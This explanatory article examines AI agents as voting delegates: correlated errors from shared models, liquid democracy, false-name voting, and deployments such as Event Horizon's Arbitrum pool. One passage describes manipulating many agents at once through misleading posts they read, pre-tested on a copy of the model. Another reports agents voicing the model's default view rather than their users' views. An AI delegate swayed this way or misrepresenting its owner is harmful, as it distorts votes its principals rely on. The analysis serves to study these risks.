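| From its notes, without asking the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent hosted outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
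| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of these agents had substantial notes about their users. Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

Low and colleagues think the agents may have been giving the model's usual view of a topic instead of using the information they had about their users. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may hold more distinctive views. The users may also have actually agreed with each other. To find out, the researchers would need to ask the users whose agents wrote similar opinions for their own views.

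Users can edit anything their agents write, and a weekly email shows them the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The email can also miss errors, because the model compares each action with the agent's notes, and an opinion that follows incorrect notes will look fine. Correcting the notes doesn't change the agent's earlier opinions in similar discussions.

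When someone proposes a new statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking. Until the agent moves it, the vote includes preferences that neither the user nor the agent has expressed.

### Why shared mistakes are worse

Suppose 100 people all want a proposal to pass, and each has a delegate with a 10% chance of wrongly voting against it. If the mistakes are independent, about ten delegates will vote against it, and the chance that a majority will do so is less than one in 10²⁴. But if the delegates all run the same model and always make the same mistakes, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will vote against the proposal their owners support.

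Most cases will fall between these extremes. If each of n delegates errs with probability p, and the correlation between any two delegates' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the share that err is

√(p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

This measures how far the share typically is from its average, which is 10% here. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Correlation between errors | 100 delegates | 1,000,000 delegates |
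|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

Adding delegates makes the result much more reliable if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, going from a hundred delegates to a million barely helps.

Shared errors are most harmful, compared with independent ones, when owners largely agree, because independent errors would then almost never change the result. In a close vote, independent errors can be just as harmful. If 55 owners prefer option a and 45 prefer option b, and each delegate independently has a 10% chance of voting against its owner's preference, option a fails to win a majority about 12% of the time.

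A shared model also gives a lot of power to whoever controls it. Event Horizon runs AI voting agents for members of DAOs. According to its *Technical specifications*, the agents use the same model, tools and reference documents, and differ only in the personality and memories that the system adds to the start of each prompt. By default they vote on every proposal automatically, and Event Horizon signs each vote with a private key belonging to the agent's account. Someone who changed the shared instructions could shift many votes at once, and someone who had the keys could cast votes without using the model.

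Outsiders could influence the agents through the material the agents read. Event Horizon's agents receive the proposal and supporting material such as discussion threads, and they can search online for news and other information. A misleading post can therefore reach many delegates at once. Its author could first test different wordings on a copy of the model. A false claim or one-sided summary might be enough, without any hidden instructions. If 60% of voters used the same kind of delegate and a post switched one in five of those delegates' votes from one option to the other, 12% of all ballots would move and the margin would change by 24 percentage points.

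Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. But in the Habermolt study, the agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models than the site's own agents, and their opinions were still just as similar to one another.

Organizers could check for shared mistakes by asking a random sample of owners how they would have voted, then comparing the answers with their delegates' ballots. If 10% of delegates were wrong, a sample of 400 would usually estimate this to within three percentage points, even with millions of delegates. The sampled owners would have to think about the question first, which delegates are supposed to save them from doing.

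### When votes pass from one delegate to another

Votes can also become concentrated when people pass them on. In liquid democracy, people can vote directly or give their vote to somebody else, who can pass it on again. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) suggests that software agents could choose representatives based on a person's policy preferences, but warns that influence could end up with whoever controls the most sophisticated agents.

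Concentrating votes can make a decision worse even when everyone delegates to someone better informed. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80% of the time, the group will be right only 80% of the time.

Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia studied this problem in 2018. In their model, voters can delegate only to acquaintances who are more likely than they are to be right. They looked for a delegation method that sometimes clearly improves on direct voting and never makes a large election noticeably less accurate. They proved that no such method exists if each voter's decision depends only on their own acquaintances. A method can meet both requirements if it uses the whole network and limits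 how many votes anyone can collect.

In 2019 Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha were more critical of liquid democracy. They found cases in which delegating to less informed people would improve the result, and proved that finding the best pattern of delegation is computationally hard. Daniel Halpern and colleagues defended liquid democracy in 2021 by showing that, under more realistic assumptions about how people choose delegates, the number of votes one person collects is likely to stay within safe limits. Experiments with 168 participants supported those assumptions.

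The number of delegates can be misleading, though, if they all depend on the same model. Suppose the 1,001 people divide their votes equally among 91 experts, each of whom is independently right 80% of the time. The majority is then almost certain to be right. If the experts are instead AI agents that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though no agent holds more than 11 votes. A limit on the votes each agent can collect would not reveal this problem.

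Paying delegates can give them another reason to vote alike. In Cardano, a blockchain network, token holders can give their votes to delegates. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, model delegates who care only about their pay and the effort of studying a proposal, and who attract more votes by working harder. They propose paying only delegates on the winning side, provided that side is large enough. This can make honest voting the best choice for a delegate who expects the others to be honest too. But they note that dishonest voting can also be stable. For example, if every delegate always voted yes without reading the proposals, they would all be paid, and a delegate who voted no instead would not be.

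### One person with many delegates

In an anonymous online vote, one person may be able to open many accounts, and AI agents can write opinions and cast ballots for all of them. Strategyproof rules don't prevent this. Suppose five people want 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and they choose a number by taking the median of their reports. Nobody can gain by lying. But if the person who wants 0.6 opens four more accounts and reports 0.6 from each, the median rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

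A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra ballots. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer proved that such rules must almost entirely ignore voters' preferences if they also treat all options alike and never make anyone worse off for taking part.

The reason is easy to see with two options. Let f(x, y) be the probability that a wins when it has x votes and b has y. If a already has at least one supporter, that person must not gain by voting again, so

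f(x + 1, y) ≤ f(x, y).

A new supporter of a must not do harm by voting either, so

f(x + 1, y) ≥ f(x, y).

So once option a has one vote, more votes for it can't change its chance of winning, and the same is true of option b. A vote of 1,000 to 1 must therefore have the same result as a vote of 1 to 1, which is a coin toss because the rule treats the options alike.

With more options, the most responsive rule of this kind picks two at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins. Otherwise, the rule tosses a coin. In the 21-voter election from the first section, everyone prefers B to D, but voters disagree about every other pair. B would win 33% of the time, A and C 25% each, and D 17%. This result depends only on the voters' unanimous preference for B over D.

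This changes when each extra ballot costs the voter something, as Liad Wagman and Conitzer showed in another 2008 paper, on elections with two options. They found a false-name-proof rule that becomes almost certain to elect the majority's choice as the electorate grows. If groups can share the cost of extra ballots, however, the best available rule is much less likely to elect that choice.

Many blockchain organizations give people votes in proportion to the tokens they own. This prevents duplicate voting, because dividing the same tokens among ten accounts adds no votes, but it gives rich members more votes.

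Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each person exactly one vote. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to check that they haven't signed up before. Other systems use government documents or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person events that all take place at the same time so that nobody can register at two of them.

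Each of these methods has drawbacks. Some people have no documents, live far from a scanner or can't attend an event. Iris scans raise privacy concerns, and Kenya suspended Worldcoin's registrations in 2023 partly for that reason. A group of friends can vouch for people who don't exist. The organization that issues credentials must also be trustworthy, because it may be able to issue false ones.

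Proof of personhood also can't show who controls a vote after registration. A person can register honestly and then sell access to their delegate, which would keep voting without further effort from that person. Technical identities for AI agents don't solve this either. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2 of 13 blockchain standards made directly for AI agents are final. Even a finished standard for identifying agents would not by itself show that two agents belong to different people.

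### AI delegates already in use

Some organizations already let AI systems vote or help decide how to vote. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, had stopped using outside advisers on shareholder votes and would rely on an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), the system will help manage votes on US companies, analyze data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. It is therefore more of an adviser than an independent voter. The votes belong to the asset manager, which has to decide what is best for its clients.

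On Polkadot, another blockchain network, a developer named Karim asked for delegated voting power that an AI system would use in referendums. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim called this a social experiment and offered to be the system's human operator. *Cybergov V0* reports that the Decentralized Voices program approved the system as a delegate, but argues that current AI should not govern alone. House of Stake, the governance body of a third network, NEAR, wants AI agents eventually to represent the preferences of thousands of token holders at once.

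Event Horizon has used AI delegates more widely. According to *Event Horizon*, the service has taken part in about 700 proposals across nine DAOs. Some of these votes may not have involved AI. When a DAO opens a vote, the service copies the proposal for its users' agents to vote on. It says it then casts all of the pool's votes in the DAO for whichever option wins among the agents.

According to L2BEAT, a research group that takes part in Arbitrum's votes, the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, delegated the voting power of 7 million of its ARB tokens to Event Horizon's pool in September 2024. The aim was to give a voice to capable members who owned few tokens. Event Horizon reported an average turnout of 15.2 voters over five proposals. With 15 voters, each had a share worth about 467,000 ARB, and any eight could direct all 7 million.

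This arrangement removed the protection that token voting gives against duplicate accounts. Inside the pool, each agent had one vote, so anyone who could create more agents could gain more influence. Event Horizon required users to obtain a Voter NFT, a digital token that its specifications describe as only a "lightweight" protection against duplicates.

Event Horizon later replaced direct voting by its members with voting by AI agents. L2BEAT objected that the DAO had never approved the change. In May 2025, Sinkas, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, asked members whether to keep the delegation as it was, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it.

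In that discussion, the delegate SEEDGov pointed out that barely 18 individuals had voted in December, yet Event Horizon now had 187 active agents, and asked who controlled them. Another delegate, Lampros DAO, noted in Sinkas's thread that a recent vote in the pool had received 212 votes, and that nobody could tell how many came from people using agents and how many from agents acting alone. Neither delegate showed that anyone was running duplicate agents. Automatic voting could explain much of the increase, because an agent votes even when its owner is away.

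Another member argued that agents were too easy to fool. L2BEAT said that a pool with 100,000 ARB would be a less attractive target for a takeover. The thread also showed how easily votes can be bought in Arbitrum. LobbyFi, a service that auctions its voting power, planned to offer all its votes on the proposal for 2.5 ETH, Ethereum's currency.

Event Horizon's own pool also voted on the proposal, with 189 of its 218 votes for cutting Event Horizon's power to 100,000 ARB. The wider DAO chose the same option, and according to an update in the same thread, a transaction to return the other 6.9 million ARB to the treasury was under way.
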